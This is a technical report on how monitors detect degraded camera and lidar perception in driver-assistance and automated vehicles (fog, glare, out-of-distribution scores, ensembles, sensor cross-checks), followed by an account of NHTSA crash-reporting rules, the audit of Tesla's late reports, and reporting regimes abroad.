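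Pixel accuracy is a poor guide to safety, as Beránek and colleagues partly acknowledge. A network could be right about 94% of pixels and still miss the one patch of mud that hides a pedestrian. A more useful test is whether the alarm comes before the object detector fails. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) ran this test on twelve types of degradation. Its camera-health score gave advance warning in seven types where a YOLOv8 detector reached a preset failure level. Lead times were among the longest for snow, fog and lens blockage, and shortest for motion blur because it damages an image abruptly.

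These classifiers may fail on a kind of degradation that nobody labelled. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) tested this with a monitor that adjusts an object detector's confidence threshold to suit the degradation in the image. The monitor's threshold was off by 0.11 on average when the training data omitted one kind of blur, compared with 0.01 when the data included it. Omitting simple noise made almost no difference. In fog, the monitor set the threshold too low even after training on fog, and the extra false detections outweighed the extra objects found.

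### Estimates of visibility range

A monitor can also measure the fog. As the previous section explained, contrast falls with distance as $C_0 e^{-\beta d}$, so two measurements of similar objects at known distances are enough to find $\beta$:

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(C_1/C_2)}{d_2 - d_1}$$

If lane markings have a contrast of 0.49 at 20 m and 0.27 at 40 m, $\beta$ is about 0.03 per metre and visibility is about 100 m. The monitor compares this range with the distance the vehicle needs to stop. With a delay of 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 6 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) needs 120 m. It would have to slow to about 60 mph to be able to stop within 100 m.

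That speed is probably still too high, because visibility range is the distance at which only 5% of the contrast remains, and a detector may need more. If it needs 20%, its range in this fog is 54 m and the safe speed is about 40 mph. The threshold therefore has to be set by testing the particular detector at known visibilities. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset built for this kind of test, contains the same scenes in clear air and at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m.

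*Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) describes a way to estimate visibility from a moving car, using two cameras to supply the distances. It cites a much earlier method that needed only one onboard camera. This kind of estimation works best in even, daytime fog. A dust plume that begins 50 m ahead doesn't affect the view of nearer lane markings, and glare doesn't follow the fog formula at all.

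### Distance from the training data

Out-of-distribution detection doesn't require anyone to list the possible degradations. It measures how far an image lies from those the network trained on, using the network's internal features, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to its output. The designer runs the training images through the network, records their features, and calculates the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. A new image with features $z$ gets the score

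$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, explains that researchers often prefer the Mahalanobis distance to straight-line distance because it takes the covariance of the features into account. Suppose one feature tracks brightness and typically varies by 10 units, while another tracks sharpness and typically varies by 1. A change of 5 units is unremarkable for brightness but extreme for sharpness. The straight-line distance is 5 for both changes, but if the features are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis distance is 0.5 for the brightness change and 5 for the sharpness change.

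Lee and colleagues proposed this use of the formula in 2018. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) notes that researchers usually set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images, which means a false-positive rate of 5%. At that rate, only about 9% of alarms would be true in the earlier base-rate example. The method also assumes that features follow a bell-shaped distribution, but *Mahalanobis++* found that they often don't. Feature vectors vary too much in length, which distorts the score, and rescaling them all to the same length helps.

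In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) used driving images to test a closely related score, which fits several bell-shaped clusters to the features instead of one. They trained a network to label every pixel in Cityscapes, a collection of city driving images without bad weather, then added simulated fog. The table gives the false-positive rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of foggy images. The last column measures how well the network's labelled areas matched the correct ones.

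| Simulated visibility | False-positive rate | Labelling accuracy (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 84% | 58.8 |
| 300 m | 45% | 56.2 |
| 150 m | 7% | 51.9 |

The score performed poorly in light fog, which had little effect on the network's performance. Schmidt and colleagues take this as a sign that detection improves when it matters most, though three fog levels are limited evidence for a correlation.

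The results on real bad weather look much better, with a false-positive rate of 0.3% on the ACDC images of fog, rain, snow and night. But the score separated A2D2, a dataset included as a minor change of setting, almost as well, at 0.6%. The score may therefore have responded to a different camera or city in ACDC as much as to the weather.

A score for the whole image can also miss small blockages. When Schmidt and colleagues painted white boxes on images to imitate a sensor fault, the score did not reliably detect boxes smaller than about 0.7% of the image. A car 60 m ahead fills about 0.15% of a widescreen image with a 50-degree field of view, so a patch of saturated pixels could hide it without setting off an alarm. Scoring each object separately doesn't solve this, because a method such as the one in *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) computes a Mahalanobis distance only for objects the detector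 has found.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble consists of several networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. The monitor gives them all the same image and uses the variation in their outputs as its score. The outputs should mostly agree where the data are clear and may differ where the data are unclear. Monte Carlo dropout, a version that needs fewer computing resources, runs one network several times with random parts switched off. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) used both to predict failures in a driving simulator. The best version scored 94% on F3, a measure that gives recall much more weight than precision.

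There is some evidence that ensembles react to the conditions ODI is investigating. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), the networks disagreed most when dense fog coincided with a low sun. But their confidence scores also become less reliable in fog. In *GroupEnsemble* (2026), adding simulated fog to Cityscapes images raised a single detector's calibration error from 11.8% to 17.1%. An ensemble had lower error, 9.8% without fog and 12.1% with it, but took 53 milliseconds per image instead of 11, which is a serious drawback on a vehicle's computer.

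Reducing uncertainty to one number can also hide it. Schmidt and colleagues tested two single networks, averaging each one's uncertainty over all pixels. To catch 95% of foggy images, they had to accept false alarms on 90% of clear images with one network and 95% with the other, barely better than raising alarms at random. Ensembles can also miss hazards because their members usually train on the same data. If that data contains few trucks parked across a road at dusk, all the members may miss one, and the measured uncertainty will be low because they agree.

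### Disagreement between sensors

A vehicle with a camera and a lidar or radar can compare what the two sensors detect. The software detects objects with each sensor separately, matches the two lists by position, and scores its perception by the objects left unmatched. This catches some errors that no camera-only method can, because the second sensor may record a car that does not appear in the image at all.

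*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a lidar could reveal objects that a camera missed. It compared a camera detector and a lidar detector on 187,544 annotated objects in nuScenes, a collection of city driving recordings. Both detectors found 38% of the objects, only the camera found 9%, only the lidar found 22%, and neither found 31%. The camera detector therefore missed 54%, and the lidar could have revealed about two-fifths of those. Within 10 m, it could have revealed 72% of the objects the camera missed. These figures overstate the danger, because many of the missed objects were distant or hidden, and some were counted as missed only because the detector put the box in roughly the wrong place. They still show how often two sensors can agree because both have missed the same object.

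False alarms would also be a problem. Since 31% of the objects were found by only one sensor, a monitor that alarmed at every mismatch would go off almost constantly. Designers need to restrict it to objects in the vehicle's path, or to mismatches that persist.

When two sensors disagree, a vehicle can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes predicting the current scene from earlier frames and the vehicle's own motion, then comparing each sensor's output with the prediction. If the radar matches the prediction and the camera doesn't, the camera is more likely to be wrong. A camera-only vehicle can compare cameras with overlapping views, but fog or a low sun may affect them at the same time.

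### Inconsistency over time

Real cars don't vanish and reappear, so a vehicle can detect degraded perception by checking whether the objects it tracks move consistently from frame to frame. If a car is 60 m ahead and the gap is closing at 5 m/s, the tracker should find it at 59.5 m a tenth of a second later. A monitor can add up the differences between predicted and measured positions, count the frames in which a tracked object is missing, and raise an alarm when, for example, the object is missing from three of the last ten frames. This needs no labels for fog or glare and no second sensor. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* describes a case in which confidence fluctuated enough to make detections inconsistent over time.

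The method works only for objects the vehicle was already tracking, so it misses a stopped car that emerges from glare too late for the detector. Tracked cars also disappear for ordinary reasons, such as turning off or passing behind a bus, so a strict threshold will produce false alarms in busy traffic.

*Lost in Fog* (2026) tested another kind of consistency on a driving model that generates written explanations of its decisions. An alarm fired when the explanation for a foggy image differed from the one for the same image without fog. In light fog, the alarm missed 24% of unsafe events, with a false-positive rate of 4%. In heavy fog, when drivers most need a warning, it missed 40%, with a false-positive rate of 10%. As tested, the method can't run in a vehicle, because it requires a fog-free image of the same scene.

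### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

An out-of-distribution monitor flags images that differ from the training data, so it can raise an alarm when perception is working and miss actual failures. Suppose a vehicle enters a town with bright red bus lanes, unlike anything in its training data. The monitor raises an alarm, although the vehicle detects every car and pedestrian correctly. Later, on a grey highway under a grey sky, the detector misses a pale trailer ahead. The monitor raises no alarm because the training data included thousands of similar scenes.

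Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, separated these two problems formally. They defined a model's scope as the set of inputs for which its output is correct:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer. They argued that a safety monitor should detect inputs outside this set, whether or not they resemble the training data. To test how much this differs from detecting novelty, they simulated a perfect novelty detector, which flagged every unfamiliar image and no familiar one, on two networks and 27 collections of unfamiliar images. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, which the network could not classify correctly, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. It did worse when the images were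 only altered, for example by blurring, and it also rejected many that the network had classified correctly. For example, the network was still right 80% of the time after one change of brightness.

These were small pictures of animals and vehicles rather than driving scenes, so the 7% doesn't carry over to a car. The argument still applies, because it requires only that a model sometimes errs on familiar input and sometimes succeeds on unfamiliar input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a broader objection. A network that has learned only to tell cars from trucks doesn't need to compute features that would distinguish a dog from both, so its features may be a poor basis for detecting novelty at all.

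Schmidt and colleagues' fog results partly answer this, because the novelty score and the damage rose together. Novelty is a reasonable warning sign for weather that covers the whole image, but a weak one for a single missed vehicle. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies Guérin and colleagues' distinction to aircraft landing, still describes novelty as at best a rough proxy for error.

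### Monitors trained on missed objects

An alternative is to train a monitor on the detector's mistakes. The designer runs the detector on annotated images, marks each frame in which it missed at least one object, and trains a second network, the monitor, to predict those marks from the detector's internal features. On the road, the monitor estimates the probability that the detector has missed an object in the current frame.

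Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, built a monitor that combines features from several stages of an image detector to flag frames in which the detector missed an object. Across two detectors and two driving datasets, the monitor failed to flag between 3% and 21% of those frames. Keser and Knoll don't report false-positive rates, but the AUROC in the test with the 3% result was only 0.72. If the trade-off between the two errors has its usual smooth shape, a monitor with that AUROC can catch 97% of the frames with a miss only by also flagging at least half of the frames without one.

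Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, report both errors, for a lidar detector on nuScenes. Their monitor uses features from four successive frames and covers the road up to 50 m ahead, where the detector missed something in 15% of test frames. At its default threshold, it flagged 66% of those frames and 37% of the others. About a quarter of its alarms were therefore true. Raising the sensitivity made the false alarms much worse:

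| Share of misses detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

Yatbaz and colleagues found that, at 99% sensitivity, every version of the monitor they tried flagged more than nine in ten good frames, so they describe it as one source of evidence among several rather than a standalone alarm. It still beat the detector's confidence scores, which did worse than guessing. They suggest that busy frames contain both more missed objects and more objects detected with high confidence, so the highest score in a frame can rise along with the risk of a miss.

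A false-positive rate of 37% is far higher than the 1% in the base-rate example, where most alarms were already false. Missed objects are much harder to detect than fog, and the published monitors can't yet detect them reliably enough to interrupt a driver.

### What the vehicle does after an alarm

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, points out that traditional safety engineering treats error detection as only one part of a monitor. The vehicle also needs a response, and the response determines how many false alarms are tolerable. The designer weighs the harm from a missed error against the harm from a false alarm. An alarm with a 32% chance of being true easily justifies a dashboard message but would rarely justify an emergency stop on a highway. Designers can therefore set a low threshold for mild responses and a higher one for drastic ones.

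A warning leaves the response to the driver, who must be paying attention, see the hazard and have time to act. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to look up and start braking travels 75 m before the car begins to slow, which is most of the visible distance in the earlier fog example. Sun glare that saturates a camera may or may not dazzle the driver too.

Slowing down requires less of the driver and gives everyone more time. The vehicle must estimate how far it can perceive and slow gently enough for the traffic behind. Slowing by 10 mph unnecessarily is annoying but seldom dangerous, so more false alarms are acceptable for slowing than for stopping.

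To hand over control, a vehicle must be able to keep driving on poor perception until a person is ready to take over. At Level 2 the driver should already be watching the road. At Level 3 the driver may be reading and needs time to look up and understand the traffic, so the alarm has to come well before perception fails. Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor could predict missed objects 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as it could detect current misses, perhaps partly because misses tend to last, but 1.5 seconds is very little time for someone who has been reading.

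A Level 4 vehicle can't rely on a person, so it must be able to stop safely by itself, which engineers call a minimal risk manoeuvre. This is the hardest response with degraded perception, because the vehicle needs to find a shoulder and check that it is empty. A second type of sensor or a detailed map would help. Stopping in the lane is simpler, but drivers behind may not see the vehicle in fog. Timing is also critical. In tests of a safety supervisor on a Renault Mégane, *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) counted any detection more than half a second late as a miss.

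## How incident reports reach regulators

When a perception failure contributes to a crash, NHTSA usually learns of it from an owner, the manufacturer or a journalist. Each tends to leave out information an investigator needs, and some crashes are not reported by any of them.

### Complaints, early-warning data and petitions

Owners can complain to NHTSA through a form called the Vehicle Owner Questionnaire. A complaint doesn't have to involve a crash, so this is one of the few ways ODI hears about near misses. However, the owner sees only what the car did. An owner may write that the car failed to brake for a truck in low sun, but won't know whether glare hid the truck from the camera, the detector scored it below the threshold, or the planning software ignored it.

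Manufacturers send NHTSA quarterly early warning reports, which include field reports (accounts of problems from dealers, fleets and the manufacturers' own staff). NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain why these reports are a poor source on automated driving. They don't identify which vehicles have a Level 2 or automated driving system, and they include a death only if somebody has made a claim or alleged a defect. Companies that operate automated vehicles without manufacturing them are exempt from reporting. A quarterly report can also arrive too late for investigators to examine the vehicle.

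A petition can lead to a review with very little evidence. In September 2026, a petitioner asked NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and included three links to video footage. ODI opened a review 16 days later. The incident table in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three social media reports from the petition and one complaint, which is probably the petition itself. It lists no crashes and no reports from the manufacturer or the early warning system.

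ODI staff also read news coverage and police reports, partly to find crashes that companies should have reported and didn't.

### The Standing General Order

NHTSA issued the Standing General Order in June 2021 to get information that early warning reports leave out. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It requires reports from the companies that NHTSA has named in it and served with a copy, of which there were 106 in 2026. These are vehicle manufacturers, suppliers of driving automation, and operators of vehicles with automated driving systems. Owners and drivers do not have to report.

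A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. An attempt to engage the system also counts, even if the system did not engage. The length of this window matters in reduced visibility because a driver may notice the danger and take over just before impact. At 30 metres per second, a 30-second window covers the last 900 m before the crash, while a five-second window covers only 150 m. With the shorter window, a crash into a stopped car in fog would not be reportable if the driver took control six seconds before impact, even though the system had driven the car into the fog at that speed.

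The deadline depends on the type of system and the severity of the crash.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Five days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the following month |
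| Less damage, but the vehicle crashed alone or struck something | No report | 15th of the following month |
| Less damage, and another vehicle struck it | No report | No report |

A crash can count as an automated vehicle's even if the vehicle hits nothing, for example if it brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide.

The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of the crash, which may be long after the crash happened. Notice includes information from any source, such as a lawsuit or a news story, even if the company has not verified it. A company that reports late or incompletely risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

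The 2025 amendment relaxed several of these rules. Companies previously had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, and had to send an update within ten days. They also had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however minor, and file a monthly report even when they had nothing to report. NHTSA said it extended the deadline because one-day reporting forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency itself often took several days to follow up. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly about the most serious crashes. The change probably makes little difference to investigations of perception failures, because fog or glare has usually gone by the next day anyway and investigators have to rely on recordings and weather data.

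A less noticed change that may matter more to them is that companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash simply because a vehicle was towed away. If a car with driver assistance engaged hits a guardrail in fog and has to be towed, the company now doesn't have to report the crash unless an airbag deploys, someone goes to hospital or a vulnerable road user is struck.

The 2026 renewal didn't change the Order's requirements. A federal agency needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget to collect information of this kind, and the previous approval, from March 2023, was for three years. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), published in May, requests another three. Most of the fourteen comments on an earlier notice supported an extension but proposed changes, which NHTSA didn't adopt. NHTSA also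 plans to make the Order a permanent regulation, which would reopen many of the same questions.

### What a public entry reveals about perception

NHTSA publishes the reports monthly as a table with one row per report. The fields most useful for finding perception failures have important limits.

| Field | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement status | Whether the system was engaged, and whether the company verified this | What the system detected |
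| Speed and movement before the crash | Whether the vehicle was turning, stopped or going straight | Why it moved or stopped |
| Lighting and weather | Broad conditions, such as darkness or fog | Visibility distance, and usually glare |
| Data availability | Whether recordings or other data exist | Their contents |
| Software version | Which release was running | Everything, if the company claims confidentiality |
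| Operating conditions | Whether the vehicle was within the conditions its system was designed for | Everything, if the company claims confidentiality |
| Narrative | The company's account of the crash | Any part the company claims is confidential |

A crash caused by sun glare would normally be recorded as occurring in daylight and clear weather, like thousands of crashes in which the camera could see well. Only the report's narrative could distinguish it. Fog is easier to find because it has a weather category, but that category covers both thin mist and fog too dense to drive in, and the earlier detector tests showed that this difference matters a lot.

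Weather and lighting are not on the list of fields that a company must update when it learns something new. If it learns a month later that the sun was directly ahead of the car, it has to update the report only if this materially changes the narrative or another listed field.

The software version, operating conditions and narrative are the only fields that a company may claim as confidential business information. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two reports in which Tesla withheld all three. In October 2025, a 2020 Model 3 stopped in a live lane of Interstate 4 in Florida, and later that month another stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. Other vehicles struck both cars, and both drivers died. The public entries show that Tesla had verified that driver assistance was engaged, and they list each car's speed as 0 mph. The reason for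 the stops is not public, and the public fields are consistent with both a false detection and a safety stop for an unresponsive driver.

ODI receives the full text of each narrative, but redaction prevents researchers, journalists and other drivers from noticing a pattern that ODI has missed.

### How crashes go missing

Tesla and some other companies learn of many crashes from data that the car sends over a mobile connection, but this method can miss some of the most serious ones. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal cite the safety researcher Phillip Koopman's point that some crashes are severe enough to destroy the hardware that sends the data. Tesla's automated system then receives nothing, as has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor reception and damaged equipment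 can prevent it from capturing some events. Because the missing crashes are not a random sample, the remaining reports may make crashes look less severe than they are.

A manufacturer also has no duty to report a crash it has no notice of, which can happen when the car sends no data and its owner calls only an insurer. This makes comparisons between manufacturers unreliable, because a company whose cars transmit detailed data will report more crashes than an equally safe competitor that depends on phone calls from customers.

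A company that has heard of a crash may still decide that it doesn't have to report it. For example, an owner might say that FSD was driving, even though the car's data don't confirm it. The Order's definition of notice covers unverified allegations, so the owner's account should be enough to require a report if the crash meets the other criteria. NHTSA has asked Tesla how it handles such cases, which suggests that the agency isn't sure Tesla reads the Order this way.

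Inconsistent labels hide other crashes. NHTSA acknowledges on its data page that companies have reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa. A search for Level 2 crashes in fog would miss any reported as automated driving crashes, and these would wrongly appear in a search for that category. In the reduced-visibility case, ODI also found limits in Tesla's own data and labelling.

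Near misses are the largest gap. If FSD heads for a stopped car in fog and the driver brakes in time, perception has failed just as badly as in a crash, but the Order doesn't require a report unless there is a physical impact. The senators mention near misses with children that workers who label Tesla's driving videos described to Reuters. NHTSA declined to add near misses to the Order in 2026 because that would increase the burden on companies. ODI can request such data once it has opened an investigation, but the data would be most useful earlier, when ODI is deciding whether to open one.

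Statistical methods can sometimes correct for missing reports, but only if investigators have some idea of why the reports are missing.

### The audit of Tesla's late reports

On 19 August 2025, ODI opened an audit query into Tesla's crash reporting, titled *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). An audit query examines whether a company has met its legal obligations rather than whether its vehicles have a defect. NHTSA (2025) had found many reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crash. The Order required Tesla to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. Tesla had submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. The company attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

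A company may report a crash months later if it has only just learned of it, so the audit depends on when Tesla received notice. In September, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) listed more than 120 late reports and asked for the date of notice in each case. It also asked about communication faults in the cars' modules, excluding modules damaged in the crash. NHTSA had also received allegations that Tesla had not reported some crashes that were described in consumer claims and happened with Autopilot or FSD engaged, and it asked for a list of them.

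NHTSA reissued the letter in October. The new version of *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) replaced the request for that list with a question about how Tesla decides whether to report crashes it learns of through complaints and lawsuits. NHTSA also asked Tesla why it had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the agency identified from an article in The Independent. According to the article's headline, Tesla had blamed a drunk driver.

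According to the letter, the sources of notice in Tesla's late reports included conversations with employees, requests for personal data and the NTSB, the federal crash investigator. Tesla apparently learned of some crashes in these ways rather than from its cars. It had also found that some of its data sources were not identifying crashes as intended, and had begun searching older data for crashes it had missed. NHTSA asked whether that search was complete.

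Tesla sent an initial response on 21 November 2025, the day its answers were due, and in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked NHTSA to withhold the parts it had marked as confidential. NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a finding or closed the audit since. Later reports should be more complete if the explanation is a software fault that Tesla has repaired, but repairing the software won't be enough if Tesla has been applying too narrow a test for what counts as notice.

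### Confidentiality, burden and disclosure

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the industry's trade association, makes the main case for lighter reporting. It argues that the Order has grown beyond its purpose. Level 2 steering assistance was available in roughly half of new vehicles in the 2025 model year, so the Order will soon cover most new cars, and the Alliance thinks such a broad duty should come from a formal regulation. It wants NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the Order, shorten the engagement window to five seconds and allow five business days for reports instead of five calendar days.

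NHTSA rejected all three proposals. It replied that Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations. The investigation of FSD in reduced visibility supports this, since it began with four reports about a Level 2 system filed under the Order. NHTSA kept the 30-second window to allow for the handover between system and driver, and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the system is in control.

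NHTSA and the Alliance also disagree about the cost. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year at two hours each, or roughly 19,200 hours and $2.4 million across the industry. The Alliance objects that this estimate leaves out crashes that companies must examine but don't end up reporting. Between 2018 and 2022, manufacturers filed an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims and notices a year under the early warning rules, and the Order defines notice more broadly than those rules do.

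The objection is fair, but the cost would still be modest. If companies spent two hours checking each of 18,000 claims, that would add 36,000 hours, or about $4.5 million at NHTSA's hourly rate. The real number of claims may be several times higher, but dozens of companies would share the cost.

The commercial argument for confidentiality is that competitors would learn from reports linking crashes to software versions which releases performed badly and in what conditions. NHTSA says that federal law bars it from releasing legitimate business secrets, even to state governments, and that it has limited confidentiality claims to three fields. NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether the information a company claims as confidential qualifies.

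Markey and Blumenthal want NHTSA to use that power. In their letter, they describe Tesla as the only company that regularly redacts details of its crashes, and ask why NHTSA lets it redact "all details". That phrase overstates the problem, since the date, severity and engagement status remain public. But the narrative is the most important field for understanding perception failures, and redacting all of it is hard to reconcile with the Order's instruction to withhold only specific information. Tesla's confidentiality claim looks weakest for the software version, which any Tesla owner can read on the car's screen, although a table of crashes by version reveals more than a version's name alone.

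Both sides cite the lack of mileage data. The Alliance argues for scaling back the Order on the grounds that crash counts without mileage have limited value. The senators want companies to report the miles driven, the number of vehicles and the operating conditions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also wants standardised mileage reporting, and Consumer Reports (2026) supports extending the Order for three years. NHTSA answers that the Order is an early warning system, not a way to rank companies, and that the agency can request mileage during an investigation. Requesting it then may be enough for ODI, but the public still cannot check a manufacturer's claim that its system is safer than a human driver.

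### Reporting duties outside the United States

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024 in countries that apply it, covers driver assistance systems. A manufacturer must notify the authority that approved its system "as soon as practical" of any safety-critical occurrence it learns of, if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. The Alliance cites this rule to support a five-second window, but the rule applies to Level 2 systems, which the Alliance wants to exempt from reporting in the United States.

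Regulation 171 also requires a report at least once a year on how the system is used and how safely it performs, so authorities receive more than crash notices. The public may see little of this information. Popa reports that the Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD (Supervised) under the regulation in April 2026 and kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request. European regulators may therefore learn more from routine reporting than NHTSA does, although the public may learn less than it does in the United States.

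EU Regulation 2022/1426, in force since September 2022, requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to report safety-relevant occurrences, including some that involve no collision. For example, they must report when a vehicle drives outside its permitted conditions or fails to stop safely when it needs to. A perception failure in fog could lead to either without causing a crash, and the Standing General Order would not cover that incident.

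China's GB 44721-2026 sets safety requirements for automated driving systems. The prefix GB means it is a mandatory national standard, while GB/T means a recommended one. The 2026 in its name is the year of publication, and manufacturers usually don't have to comply with a mandatory standard in China until some time after it is published.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but most of the system depends on further regulations, and the government plans full implementation for the second half of 2027. The Act will allow ministers to require safety information from companies responsible for self-driving vehicles, and it makes withholding or falsifying it a crime in some circumstances. It also covers traffic infractions, so the regulator can learn of a vehicle that runs a red light without hitting anyone. The Act provides for specialist inspectors, closer in role to the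 NTSB than to ODI, who will investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame or liability.

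## What a small number of reports can establish

NHTSA opened its investigation of FSD with four crashes and was examining nine by July 2026, in a fleet of about 3.2 million vehicles. How much so few crashes can prove depends mostly on how investigators chose them and whether they share a cause.

### From reports to a case series

A case series is a set of incidents that all meet one written definition. ODI calls each incident a subject crash. In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA defined a subject crash as one in the United States, in reduced visibility, with FSD engaged at any point from 15 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The car's data or a later assessment can establish the reduced visibility, but a consumer's allegation is also enough. A crash also counts if the Tesla hit nothing but allegedly contributed to another vehicle's collision, as under the Standing General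 Order.

Small changes to such a definition can change the count a lot. The table applies three definitions to eight invented crashes. The narrow one requires that the system was engaged at impact (the driver had not taken over), that the car itself hit something, and that recordings confirm glare, fog or dust. The middle one is ODI's. The wide one uses the 30-second window from the Standing General Order and accepts any bad weather or darkness.

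| Invented crash | Narrow | ODI's | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits a stopped truck in fog | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Car hits a barrier in a dust cloud | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driver takes over 5 seconds before hitting a car in sun glare | No | Yes | Yes |
| Owner blames glare, but no recording survives | No | Yes | Yes |
| Car brakes in fog and two cars behind it collide | No | Yes | Yes |
| Driver takes over 20 seconds before a crash in fog | No | No | Yes |
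| Car hits a mailbox in ordinary rain | No | No | Yes |
| Car hits a parked van on a dark road, within headlight range | No | No | Yes |
| **Count** | **2** | **5** | **8** |

The narrow definition leaves out crashes in which the driver noticed the danger too late, while the wide one mixes the suspected problem with ordinary bad-weather crashes. Either could be defensible, but investigators have to choose one before they count and use it for any comparison vehicles too. If they loosen it whenever a new crash almost fits, the count will grow even if the cars haven't changed.

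ODI's definition of a subject crash doesn't include the alleged failure to warn the driver, so a crash counts even if FSD gave a timely warning and the driver ignored it. This is sensible, because otherwise investigators would be assuming the failure they are trying to establish. But it also means that the nine subject crashes don't by themselves establish that FSD failed to warn the driver nine times.

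Investigators then use the definition to search every source: complaints, early warning data, Standing General Order reports, news stories, police reports and the manufacturer's own files. Relying on one source can badly mislead them. When the FSD case opened, NHTSA listed none of the first four crashes under owner complaints or early warning data. The July 2026 letter gives report numbers under the Order for only seven of the nine crashes, so ODI probably learned of the other two in another way.

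A single crash can produce a complaint, a news story, a lawsuit and several versions of a company report. Investigators match these by vehicle identification number, date and place, and merge them into one record. Merging is better than deleting the extras because each source may contain details the others lack, such as glare in the owner's complaint or the software version in the company's report.

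For each subject crash, NHTSA asked Tesla for the time and coordinates, the type of road, the FSD and firmware versions, and the speed at impact. It also asked how many visibility alerts the car gave during the drive, whether they were visual or audible, and how long before the crash the last one came. The request did not include the visibility condition itself, so investigators have to work that out from video and other records. They can calculate the sun's position from the time and coordinates. Most of the crash reports already include injuries and damage.

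### Automated searches of complaint texts

Software can help ODI find the relevant complaints among the thousands it receives. Suppose 12 of a month's 6,000 complaints describe a perception failure in reduced visibility, and a text classifier finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The classifier would flag about 11 relevant complaints and 60 irrelevant ones. An investigator can read all 71 in a day, so this ratio is workable for screening complaints, though it would be poor for a warning in a car.

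Such a classifier is hard to test fairly. *The record is part of the task* (2026) describes a test on 16,626 US recall campaigns, in which classifiers had to assign each campaign to one of 16 component categories. The researchers held out 3,325 campaigns for testing. Because 39% of the texts describing a defect's consequences were exact copies of another campaign's, a random split would have put some of the same text in both the training and test sets. The researchers therefore kept campaigns with identical text on the same side of the split. They also masked words that gave away the category, since a recall text often names the faulty part, and checked performance across filing years.

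Manufacturers wrote these texts, which are short and formulaic, while owners' complaints vary much more. The correct answers also depend partly on judgement, because NHTSA assigns the categories itself and acknowledges that this is somewhat subjective.

Police narratives are a closer match for complaints. *Improving Crash Data Quality with Large Language Models* (2025) tested ways to improve records of secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier crash, using Kentucky crash narratives from 2015 to 2022. It compared language models given only instructions, smaller models trained for the task, and older statistical classifiers. The paper also describes how seven students learned to check 20 coded details against each narrative. People would need to check a complaint classifier in a similar way, including a sample of the complaints it did not flag, to find out what it missed.

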